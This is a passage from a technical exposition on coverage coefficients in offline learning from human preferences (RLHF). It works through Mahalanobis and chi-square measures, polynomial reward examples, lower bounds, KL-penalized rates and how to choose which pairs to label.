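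$$C^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta.$$

The quantity $\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* between the mean features, a distance measured in standard deviations of the data and adjusted for correlation between features. With a single feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations between the two means. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the coefficient is infinite when $\Delta$ has a nonzero component in a direction along which the data do not vary, and otherwise a pseudo-inverse replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$.

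With linear rewards, the coefficient depends on the target only through its mean. On the line, a target that produces $t = -5$ half the time and $t = 6$ half the time has the same mean as data spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Its coefficient is therefore zero, even though both responses are far from the data. Zero is correct because every linear reward gives the target and the data the same average.

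The earlier example of answers that vary in length and number of worked examples shows the effect of correlation. If both features are measured in standard deviations and their correlation in the data is 0.95, a target that raises both by one standard deviation has a squared coefficient of 0.51. The squared coefficient is 5.1 for a target that raises only length by one standard deviation, and 20 for one that also lowers the number of examples by one standard deviation. As the correlation approaches 1, the last two coefficients grow without limit and the first approaches 0.5.

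Data can also vary too little in the right direction. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example that carries over to preferences. The data contain two equally common kinds of response, with features $(z, 1-z)$ and $(1-z, z)$, and the target's features are $(1, 0)$. The squared coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2z-1)^{-2}$. It grows as the two kinds' features become more alike, from 2 at $z = 0.75$ to 50 at $z = 0.55$, and is infinite at $z = 0.5$.

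### The covariance of feature differences

A comparison depends on the features only through the difference $\phi(y^0) - \phi(y^1)$. The average outer product of this difference with itself is $2\Sigma$, so the linear formula can also be written as $C^2 = \Delta^\top S^{-1} \Delta$, where $S$ is the covariance of feature differences. Analyses of learning from observed rewards usually use the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over raw features, which gives wrong answers here.

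Suppose the score $t$ on the line is uniform between 0 and 1, and the feature is $t + 10$. Adding 10 doesn't change any comparison, and the variance is still 1/12. The target at $t = 1.5$ is 1 above the mean, so its squared coefficient is $\tfrac12 \times 12 = 6$. But the average squared feature is now about 110, and using it in place of the variance gives 0.0045. The data would then appear to cover the target over a thousand times better than they do.

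For a language model, the same mistake can arise from variation between prompts. Suppose the lengths of answers in a dataset have a standard deviation of 100 words, mostly because some questions need longer answers, while answers to the same question have a standard deviation of only 20 words. For a target that adds 40 words to every answer, the within-prompt standard deviation gives a squared coefficient of $\tfrac12 (40/20)^2 = 2$, while the overall standard deviation gives $\tfrac12 (40/100)^2 = 0.08$. The correct value is 2, because only within-prompt variation appears in the comparisons.

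The Mahalanobis form conveniently stays the same when the features are rescaled or recombined. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, criticize measures based on the smallest singular value of a feature matrix because multiplying every feature by a constant changes those measures arbitrarily. Such measures also ignore which target the learner wants to match.

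### The linear coefficient of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues arrived at the linear case first, with a theorem that compares the learned policy with the optimal policy or any other. Their coefficient is

$$\Big\lVert (\Sigma_{\mathcal D} + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\phi] - v\big)\Big\rVert_2, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\phi(y_i^1)-\phi(y_i^0)\big)\big(\phi(y_i^1)-\phi(y_i^0)\big)^\top.$$

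Here $v$ is a reference vector that the user chooses and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a regularization parameter. If $v$ is the data's mean feature vector and $\lambda$ is zero, then $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ approaches $2\Sigma$ and the expression approaches $C$ from the formula above as the sample grows. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, which also serves as a baseline. Because $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ comes directly from the recorded pairs, their version needs no assumption about how the pairs were chosen.

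Zhan and colleagues check that their general theorem recovers this result up to logarithmic factors. They replace the average over the data distribution in their coefficient with an average over the recorded pairs, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds their coefficient by the linear one. Their dependence on the flatness of the sigmoid is also somewhat better because it involves the range of the rewards, whereas the earlier bound uses the product of the largest feature norm and the largest weight norm. That product is at least as large as the range and can be much larger.

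The parameter $\lambda$ keeps the coefficient finite when the data do not vary in some direction, but it does not create coverage. In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, the coefficient multiplies

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid and $B$ bounds the length of the weight vector. Their suggested $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$, which makes both terms equal. In a direction without any data, the coefficient then grows like $\sqrt n$ while this factor shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Their product stays at about $B$ times the target's displacement in that direction, however many comparisons the learner has.

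An unrestricted class over a finite set of responses is a linear class with one indicator feature per response. Zhu and colleagues note that $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose nodes are the responses and whose edges join the pairs that people compared. Its zero eigenvalue is harmless because it corresponds to raising every reward equally, which leaves differences in reward unchanged. If the graph is connected, every difference in reward can be learned. Suppose half the comparisons are between A and B, half are between B and C, and the learner wants to know how much better C is than A. The squared coefficient is 4, whereas it would be 1 if every comparison were between A and C. So the target's response has to occur in the data, but people need not have compared it directly with the baseline's.

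With independent draws from $\mu$, the linear formula for these indicator features gives

$$C^2 = \frac12 \sum_y \frac{(\pi_{\text{tar}}(y) - \mu(y))^2}{\mu(y)},$$

which is half the chi-square divergence again.

### Classes between linear and unrestricted

Any class spanned by finitely many functions is linear with those functions as features. A change of coordinates makes the comparison with the unrestricted class plain. Remove the constant function, which comparisons cannot detect, and replace the rest by combinations $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k$ that have mean zero and variance one under $\mu$ and are uncorrelated with each other. An error is then $e = \sum_j a_j \psi_j$. Its variance is $\sum_j a_j^2$ and its average over the target is $\sum_j a_j b_j$, where $b_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\psi_j]$. The worst choice of $a$ is proportional to $b$, which gives

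$$C^2 = \frac12 \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j^2, \qquad b_j = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,w\,\psi_j\,].$$

The second expression for $b_j$ is the coordinate of the density ratio along $\psi_j$. The squared coefficient is therefore half the squared length of the density ratio's projection onto the class, excluding the constant.

Adding a function $\psi_{k+1}$ raises $C^2$ by $b_{k+1}^2/2$, which is zero if the function has the same average under the target as under the data. As the class grows until it can approximate any function, the sum rises to the chi-square divergence, which may be infinite. $C^2$ can be small even when the density ratio is very large, provided that most of the ratio is orthogonal to the possible errors in the reward.

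The example with three responses fits this description. The density ratio is 10 on C and zero on A and B. If B and C share a feature, so that their errors are always equal, the class has one function, which equals 1 on B and C and $-1$ on A. Its average under the target is 1, so $C^2$ is 0.5, compared with 4.5 for the full density ratio. The other 4 comes from the contrast between B and C, where this class allows no error.

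Duan and Wang introduced a quantity of this form, which this article calls the *restricted chi-square divergence*. For a class $\mathcal Q$ of functions that includes the constants, they define it as

$$\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(p_1, p_2) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[f]^2}{\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[f^2]} - 1.$$

In the coordinates above, the supremum is $1 + \sum_j b_j^2$, where the 1 comes from the constant function. Subtracting it leaves $\sum_j b_j^2$, so $C^2 = \tfrac12 \chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(\pi_{\text{tar}}, \mu)$. The divergence's denominator squares $f$ without first subtracting its mean. Including the constants in $\mathcal Q$ and then subtracting 1 removes the constant component, as taking feature differences does for preferences. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the divergence from linear to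 general differentiable classes.

Duan and Wang study a different task, estimating the value of one given policy from observed rewards in a process with $H$ steps. Apart from terms that vanish faster, they show that the best achievable error from $N$ observed transitions is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1 + \chi^2_{\mathcal Q}}{N}}.$$

The 1 remains here because the evaluator must also learn the overall level of reward, so its error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ even for the policy that generated the data. A learner with preferences measures only an advantage over the baseline, which is known to be zero for that policy.

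Duan and Wang also emphasize that one can estimate the restricted divergence for a linear class from a dataset, because it depends only on a mean vector and a finite matrix. The calculation is even easier for preferences because it needs no labels. One samples responses from the target policy, averages their features, and compares the result with the mean and covariance of the features in the data. The unrestricted divergence requires the density ratio. Rare, large values of this ratio can dominate the average, and a finite sample may miss them.

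### Polynomial rewards on the line

The two targets on the line make the dependence on the class concrete. The data are uniform between 0 and 1. Target A is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and target B always produces $t = 1.5$. Let the class consist of all polynomials up to some degree $k$. The uncorrelated functions are then the Legendre polynomials $P_j$, moved to this interval and rescaled:

$$\psi_j(t) = \sqrt{2j+1}\;P_j(2t-1).$$

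For target B, the argument $2t - 1$ equals 2, where the Legendre polynomials of degrees 1 to 5 take the values 2, 5.5, 17, 55.375 and 185.75. The squared coefficient is $\tfrac12\sum_j (2j+1)P_j(2)^2$. Degree 1 gives $\tfrac12 \times 3 \times 4 = 6$, and degree 2 adds $\tfrac12 \times 5 \times 30.25 \approx 75.6$, for a total of about 82.

For target A the density ratio is 2 on the upper half of the interval and 0 on the lower half, so the divergence is 1 and the unrestricted value of $C^2$ is 0.5. The linear function contributes 0.375 to this value. The quadratic contributes nothing because it is symmetric about the middle of the interval, so its average over the upper half is the same as over the whole.

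The number of comparisons that suffices is proportional to $C^2$ and to the logarithm of the size of the class. For a linear class, this logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The table converts the numbers above into sample sizes, assuming that 1,000 comparisons suffice for target A with a linear reward and that the reward range and desired accuracy stay fixed.

| Reward class | $C^2$, target A | Comparisons, target A | $C^2$, target B | Comparisons, target B |
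|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 0.375 | 1,000 | 6 | 16,000 |
| Degree 2 | 0.375 | 2,000 | 82 | 435,000 |
| Degree 3 | 0.430 | 3,400 | 1,093 | 8.7 million |
| Degree 4 | 0.430 | 4,600 | 14,892 | 159 million |
| Degree 5 | 0.451 | 6,000 | 204,659 | 2.7 billion |
| Any function | 0.5 | no finite figure | infinite | infinite |

For target A, almost all of the increase comes from the number of features to learn. The last row has no finite figure because the bound's measure of class size is infinite for the class of all functions on an interval, even though the coefficient is only 0.5.

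For target B, the coefficient itself becomes very large, because a polynomial can stay small throughout the interval and be huge a short way outside it. The degree-5 function $\psi_5$ has a standard deviation of 1 over the data but a value of about 616 at $t = 1.5$. An error of this shape with a standard deviation of only 0.01 on the data therefore changes target B's reward by about 6.

Each additional degree multiplies the squared coefficient by a factor that approaches $(2 + \sqrt 3)^2 \approx 13.9$. This factor depends on the distance from the data. For a target that always produces $t = 1.1$, it approaches about 3.5, and the squared coefficient rises from 2.2 at degree 1 to 354 at degree 5. At the edge of the data, $t = 1$, the squared coefficient at degree $k$ is $k(k+2)/2$, which grows quadratically rather than exponentially and equals 17.5 at degree 5.

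At every finite degree, the data cover target B in the sense that the coefficient is finite, even though they do not contain B's response. By degree 3 or 4, however, the coefficient is too large for this coverage to be useful to anyone paying for labels. In this example, the shift from feature-direction coverage to response-space coverage is gradual as the degree increases.

A designer might therefore choose degree 1, but this requires a stronger realizability assumption, which may be impossible to check with the available comparisons. Suppose the true reward has a slight curvature, in the shape of $\psi_2$, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over the data. A linear fit would then be off by about 0.12 on target B's reward. Detecting the curvature when win rates are near one half would take tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than the 16,000 in the table for the linear class.

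### Lower bounds

The chi-square formula evaluates a coefficient that appears in an upper bound on the loss. A better algorithm might in principle avoid the dependence on it. Zhan and colleagues rule this out for learners who know nothing about the reward beyond its range. Their Theorem 3 takes any $D > 1$ and considers all problems in which the density ratio of the optimal policy is at most $D$. For a suitable data distribution, every algorithm has an expected loss on at least one of these problems of order

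$$\min\left\{D - 1,\ \sqrt{\frac{D-1}{n}}\right\}.$$

The proof for $D \ge 2$ uses only two responses. The rare one makes up a fraction $1/D$ of the data and has a reward of either $\tfrac12 + x$ or $\tfrac12 - x$, while the common one has a reward of $\tfrac12$. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to at least $x$, so a policy that does well in one case does badly in the other. Only pairs that contain both responses help to distinguish the cases, and at most a fraction $2/D$ of the pairs do. Each such comparison provides information of order $x^2$, so the cases remain hard to distinguish as long as $n x^2 / D$ is below some constant. Setting $x$ to about $\sqrt{D/n}$ gives the result.

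For example, if $D = 100$ and there are 10,000 comparisons, only about 200 of them involve both responses. The argument then gives $x \approx 0.055$ and an expected loss of at least 0.005 in one of the two cases.

In these hard problems the density ratio equals $D$ on every response that the target gives, which is the condition for $C^2$ to reach $(D-1)/2$. The lower bound is therefore of order $C/\sqrt n$ once $n$ is large, the same dependence on $C$ and $n$ as in the upper bound. It lacks two factors of the upper bound, the flatness of the sigmoid and the size of the reward class, so it does not show that either is necessary. The lower bound is also consistent with the much smaller coefficients of linear classes, because the reward in the proof can be wrong about only the rare response, and a class whose features tie that response to common ones would exclude such an error.

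For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound that does include the size of the class. With $d > 6$ features and a large enough sample size $n$, they construct a feature map and a family of problems whose coefficients, measured without a baseline, are at most $\Lambda$. Every algorithm loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in the family. This lower bound matches their upper bound in its dependence on the coefficient, the number of features and the sample size.

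Amortila and colleagues describe a result for observed rewards that avoids the factor $\sqrt d$. The error in estimating the value of one policy fixed in advance depends on the coverage of that policy's mean feature vector and does not grow with $d$. The usual bound contains $d$ because it holds for all feature directions at once, while evaluating a single policy requires only one direction. A learner that searches for a good policy has to guard against errors in evaluating many candidates, and the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues shows that this makes search harder than evaluation in the worst case.

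## Coverage of average error, squared error and error at single responses

The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues averages the error of one reward function over the target policy's responses, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Other analyses square the errors before averaging, or take the worst reward function separately at each response. For the same data and target policy, the resulting coverage measures can differ by a factor as large as the number of features.

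### Definitions and order

As in the previous section, suppose both responses in a pair come independently from the data distribution $\mu$, which is also the baseline. Let $e$ be the error of a candidate reward function, and let $\bar e(y) = e(y) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[e]$ be the same error with its mean over the data removed. (For a language model, one removes the mean separately for each prompt.) The *average-error*, *squared-error* and *pointwise* measures of coverage are

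$$M_{\text{avg}} = \sup_e \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\bar e]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar e^2]}, \qquad M_{\text{sq}} = \sup_e \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\bar e^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar e^2]}, \qquad M_{\text{pt}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{tar}}}\left[\sup_e \frac{\bar e(y)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar e^2]}\right].$$

For a class that is symmetric around the true reward, $M_{\text{avg}}$ is $2C^2$. The factor of two comes from comparing pairs, and this section omits it. The supremum inside $M_{\text{pt}}$ is the *D²-divergence* of the response $y$, written $D^2(y)$. It is the largest possible ratio of a reward function's squared error at $y$ to its mean squared error on the data.

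The measures satisfy $M_{\text{avg}} \le M_{\text{sq}} \le M_{\text{pt}}$. The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares for each error $e$, and taking the supremum over $e$ preserves this. The second holds because the ratio $\bar e(y)^2 / \mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar e^2]$ is at most $D^2(y)$ at each response $y$. Its average over the target is therefore at most $M_{\text{pt}}$ for every $e$, and so is the supremum of these averages.

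In $M_{\text{pt}}$, the worst reward function can differ from one response to another, even if no single function in the class is that wrong at every response. If the target gives only one response, as target B does on the line, the average is over that response alone, so the measures are equal.

If the density ratio never exceeds $D$, then $M_{\text{sq}} \le D$ and $M_{\text{avg}} \le D - 1$ for every reward class. No such bound holds for $M_{\text{pt}}$.

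### The linear case

For rewards that are linear in features $\phi$, let $\Sigma$ and $\Delta$ again be the data's feature covariance and the target's mean feature difference. Let $\Lambda$ be the average over the target of $\bar\phi\bar\phi^\top$, where $\bar\phi$ is the feature vector minus its mean over the data. Then

$$M_{\text{avg}} = \Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad M_{\text{sq}} = \lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}\Lambda\Sigma^{-1/2}\big), \qquad M_{\text{pt}} = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Lambda\big).$$

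The average-error measure is the squared norm of the mean feature difference, as in the previous section. The squared-error measure is the *relative condition number*, the largest ratio of the target's mean square to the data's variance in any feature direction. The trace sums these ratios over all directions, so it can be up to $k$ times the largest one, where $k$ is the number of features.

Since $\Lambda = \Delta\Delta^\top + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(\phi)$, the trace also splits into two parts:

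$$M_{\text{pt}} = M_{\text{avg}} + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}(\phi)\big).$$

The second part comes from variation among the target's own responses. If the target is the data distribution, $M_{\text{avg}}$ is 0, $M_{\text{sq}}$ is 1 and $M_{\text{pt}}$ is $k$. For the earlier target that produces $t=-5$ or $t=6$ with equal probability, with a linear reward, $M_{\text{avg}}$ is 0 but $M_{\text{sq}}$ and $M_{\text{pt}}$ are both 363.

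### Target A with polynomials of growing degree

Target A is uniform on the upper half of the interval that the data cover, so its density ratio is at most 2. For polynomials up to degree $k$ with the constant removed, the features are the rescaled Legendre polynomials $\psi_j$ from the previous section. The data covariance is then the identity matrix, and $M_{\text{pt}}$ is the sum of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[\psi_j^2]$ over $j$. Each $\psi_j^2$ is symmetric about the middle of the interval, so its average over the upper half equals its average over the whole interval, which is 1. The pointwise measure is therefore exactly $k$.

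| Degree $k$ | $M_{\text{avg}}$ | $M_{\text{sq}}$ | $M_{\text{pt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 10 |

As $k$ grows, $M_{\text{avg}}$ tends to the chi-square divergence, which is 1. $M_{\text{sq}}$ tends to 2, because a polynomial of high degree can put nearly all its squared error in the upper half. $M_{\text{pt}}$ grows without limit, even though the data cover everything the target covers.

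This dependence is in addition to the usual dependence on the size of the class. With a linear class, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is already roughly proportional to $k$, so a sample-size bound that multiplies it by $M_{\text{pt}}$ grows as $k^2$ for target A, while one that uses $M_{\text{avg}}$ grows as $k$. Real reward models can have many features. For example, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fits linear rewards to 3,072 features of a language model's answers. If the data varied in all 3,072 directions, the pointwise measure would be 3,072 even for the policy that produced the data.

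### Why analyses use pointwise uncertainty

$D^2(y)$ is computationally convenient because a learner can fit one reward function $\hat r$, subtract a penalty $\beta D(y)$ at each response, and optimize the result as an ordinary reward. If $\beta$ is large enough, the penalized reward is below the true reward everywhere, and the learned policy loses at most $2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[D(y)] \le 2\beta\sqrt{M_{\text{pt}}}$. FREEHAND obtains the smaller $M_{\text{avg}}$, but it must search over whole policies, which is harder.

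Di, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring this kind of penalty to nonlinear function classes. They work with observed rewards, and their functions $f$ predict the total future reward from a state-action pair $z$. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, they define

$$D^2(z;\mathcal{D}) = \sup_{f_1,f_2} \frac{\big(f_1(z)-f_2(z)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f_1(z_i)-f_2(z_i)\big)^2/\sigma^2(z_i) + \lambda}.$$

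The weights $1/\sigma^2$ reduce the influence of noisy observations, and $\lambda$ keeps the denominator positive. The denominator is a sum over the dataset, so this version shrinks roughly as $1/n$. In the linear case it is a weighted form of the squared norm $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$. The paper's regret bound depends on the class through $\sqrt{\log\mathcal{N}}$, whereas an earlier bound for differentiable classes depended on $\log\mathcal{N}$.

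Di and colleagues also assume that, for some constant $m > 0$, any two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f_1-f_2)^2] \ge m \max_z (f_1(z)-f_2(z))^2$. This is equivalent to bounding the population version of $D^2(z)$ by $1/m$ at every $z$, so the assumption is an all-policy condition even though the algorithm is pessimistic.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

With the usual KL penalty towards a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training maximizes

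$$J_\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\eta r)$, so it changes smoothly with $r$, and a small error in the reward causes a second-order loss. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, $\eta$ is 1, and the learner overrates one of them by 0.1. It chooses that response 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125 in $J_\eta$. An error half as large causes a quarter of the loss. Without the penalty, an error of 0.1 can make the learner choose a response that is worse by almost 0.1.

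*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss by $\eta$ times the mean squared reward error under an intermediate policy, which is optimal for some mixture of the true and the estimated reward. This policy is unknown, so the paper controls the error under it by bounding $D^2(y)$ over all responses. The mean squared error on the data falls as $1/n$, so the loss does too, and the required sample size grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

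Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, remove the all-policy condition by using pessimism. They subtract $\beta D(y)$ from the fitted reward, which makes the error $\hat r - r^*$ negative or zero everywhere with high probability. Moving from the policy that is optimal for $r^*$ towards the learned one then shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. (Formally, a quantity that is never positive cannot be positively correlated with its own square.) The mean squared error is therefore largest under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ itself, and the bound involves only that policy. The number of samples that suffices is of order

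$$\frac{\eta\, D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal{N}}{\epsilon}, \qquad D^2_{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[D^2(y)].$$

This is the pointwise measure for the optimal policy, without subtracting the data mean, because the main results concern observed rewards. An appendix extends these results to preferences with a version of $D^2$ for pairs. The squared-error measure would be enough to control the fitted reward before the penalty is applied, but it does not control the penalty itself, because $D(y)$ need not belong to the reward class.

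Their lower bound contains a different quantity, the largest density ratio $C^{\pi^*}$. For small $\epsilon$, any algorithm needs at least about $\eta\, C^{\pi^*}\log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon$ samples on some problem, so a coverage factor multiplying $1/\epsilon$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Zhao, Ji and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two bounds. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts with two equally common answers each, and the policy always gives one of the two. The largest density ratio is then 2. If every answer can have its own reward, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is 2,000, because each reward can be wrong independently of the others. With linear rewards, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ can be the smaller of the two quantities, since it can be small even for responses that the data rarely contain.

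Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty seems to remove coverage from the bound. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that order $\eta\log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon$ samples suffice, without pessimism, for penalties built from a strongly convex function, including the chi-square penalty. The penalty is so steep that both the optimal and the learned policy remain close to the data, and the loss depends only on the reward error there. In their simulations with linear rewards, three data distributions of different quality led to nearly the same loss under the chi-square penalty when there were many samples, but the differences persisted under the KL penalty.

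This guarantee is for the penalized objective, however, and the sample size depends on coverage again when the aim is to match a target policy's plain reward. With a penalty of $\chi^2/(2\eta)$, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the penalized optimum has a plain reward at most $\epsilon + \chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}},\mu)/(2\eta)$ below the target's. Making the second term equal to $\epsilon$ requires $\eta = \chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}},\mu)/(2\epsilon)$. Substituting this $\eta$ into the sample size gives order $\chi^2(\pi_{\text{tar}},\mu)\log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon^2$, which has the same dependence on coverage and accuracy as FREEHAND's bound for an unrestricted class. The fast rate applies when $\eta$ is fixed because the designer wants the penalty as part of the objective.

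### Doing without pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach the $1/\epsilon$ rate under a KL penalty by optimizing the maximum-likelihood reward, without a confidence set or a penalty for uncertainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward has a density ratio to the reference policy of at most $e^\eta$. If the data also come from the reference policy, the squared-error measure is at most $e^\eta$ for all these policies, including the unknown intermediate one.

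For Bradley-Terry preferences, their sufficient number of comparisons is

$$\frac{6\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, C_{\text{ref}}\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of reward functions in a finite class. The coefficient $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest density ratio between a pair of responses from the reference policy and a pair from the dataset. It does not depend on the reward class, and it equals 1 if the reference policy generated the data. The factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 120 at $\eta = 1$, 1.8 million at $\eta = 5$ and 79 billion at $\eta = 10$, so the bound is practical only for a strong penalty. Wu and colleagues also prove a $1/\epsilon$ rate for preferences that no reward function can represent, with a still larger exponential factor.

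Lee and colleagues study greedy policies without a KL penalty, using observed rewards. For a policy that gives one answer $\pi(x)$ to each prompt, they define $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x[1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi(x)\mid x)]$. If the centred reward error on the data has root mean square $\gamma$, a pessimistic policy loses at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$. The quantity under the root is the chi-square divergence of the optimal policy. For the greedy policy they replace $C(\pi^*)$ with

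$$C_{\mathcal{F}}^{\infty} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{F}}(x)} \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{F}}(x)$ contains the answers that are optimal under at least one function in the class $\mathcal{F}$. This is an all-policy coefficient, but answers that no reward function would put first do not count.

Suppose there are eleven answers with scores 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1. In the data, each end has probability 1/4, and the nine answers between them share the remaining half equally. A linear reward with nonzero slope has its maximum at an end, so $C_{\mathcal{F}}^\infty - 1$ is 3, compared with 17 if every answer could come out best. The reward class only shortens the list of answers that can come out best, and the bound still depends on how often each of them occurs in the data. For the policy that always answers 1, $M_{\text{avg}}$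 is only 1.6, since comparisons among all eleven answers help to determine the slope. The greedy policy is simpler because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it does not require knowing $\gamma$ or the probabilities of answers in the data, both of which their pessimistic policy needs.

### Choosing which pairs to label

All the measures depend on which responses people compare, so a designer who can choose the pairs can improve coverage before collecting any labels. On the line with linear rewards, uniform data give target B a squared coefficient $C^2$ of 6, now including the factor of one half for pairs. Drawing both responses independently from the two ends of the interval lowers it to 2. Always comparing one end with the other lowers it to 1, which would reduce the 16,000 comparisons in the earlier table to about 2,700. But comparisons between two fixed points cannot show that the true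 reward is curved.

For linear classes, such choices can reduce pointwise uncertainty only so far. If the data vary in every direction, the average of $D^2(y)$ over the data is always $k$, so the maximum of $D^2(y)$ is at least $k$. Some data distribution attains this bound, by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from experimental design. For polynomials of degree 5 on an interval, uniform data give a maximum of 35, at the endpoints, while the best distribution gives 5.

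Zhao, Ye and colleagues choose responses in two stages, with new labels in between. The first stage samples from the reference policy until the estimated reward is accurate to about $1/\eta$ at every response, which takes order $\eta^2D^2\log\mathcal{N}$ samples, where $D^2$ is now the maximum over responses. At that accuracy, the policy fitted to the estimate has a bounded density ratio to the optimal one. The second stage samples from this fitted policy and takes order $\eta\log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon$ samples. The total therefore has separate terms for $D^2$ and $1/\epsilon$ instead of their product. For $\eta = 5$, $D^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants and $\log\mathcal{N}$, the two stages take about 75,000 samples, compared with 50 million from the reference policy alone.

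Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the recorded trajectories fixed and choose only which pairs to label. For trajectories $y^0$ and $y^1$, let $u(y^0,y^1)$ be the largest disagreement between any two plausible reward functions about the probability that a labeller prefers $y^0$. Their coefficient is a ratio of averages,

$$C_R = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y^0\sim\pi^*,\,y^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[u(y^0,y^1)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y^0,y^1\sim\mathcal{D}}[u(y^0,y^1)]},$$

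where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded trajectories. The worst case is inside both averages, so the denominator may involve different reward functions from the numerator.

Labelling the pairs with the largest $u$ raises the denominator, so the coefficient for the labelled pairs becomes $\alpha C_R$ with $\alpha \le 1$. Pace and colleagues multiply this coefficient by a bound on the average uncertainty of the labelled pairs. That bound is the same whichever pairs the learner selects, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a smaller bound on the loss. The derivation of the uncertainty bound has a gap, because the likelihood argument bounds the average error of each plausible reward function separately, while $u$ is computed from the worst plausible function for each pair. An average of maxima can exceed the maximum of the averages, and for linear rewards the factor can be of order $\sqrt{k}$, as the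 value of $M_{\text{pt}}$ for target A illustrates.

Selecting the most uncertain pairs can also waste labels on feature directions that do not affect which policy is best, so Pace and colleagues propose Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from the recorded trajectories. It finds the policies optimal under some plausible reward function, simulates the two whose trajectories lead to the most disagreement, and asks for a comparison of their trajectories. The theorem for this method contains no reward coefficient, but its proof has the same gap.

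The experiments support the method independently of the proof. Pace and colleagues count the comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the optimal return on a 100-point scale. In a grid world, random pairs from the dataset take 105 comparisons on average, the most uncertain pairs 66, and simulated pairs 49. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the most uncertain pairs take 642 and simulated pairs 225.

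## Rewards built up from the steps of a trajectory

Many reward functions sum a contribution from each step of a trajectory. Under such a reward, comparisons of whole trajectories also give information about trajectories that combine the same steps in other ways. The gain in coverage can be exponential in the number of steps, but it depends on how choices at different steps are correlated in the data.

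### Twenty steps with two actions each

Suppose a trajectory consists of 20 choices between action 1 and action 2. Under the data distribution, which is also the baseline, the choices are independent and uniformly random. The target policy always takes action 1, so its trajectory has probability $2^{-20}$ in the data, about one in a million.

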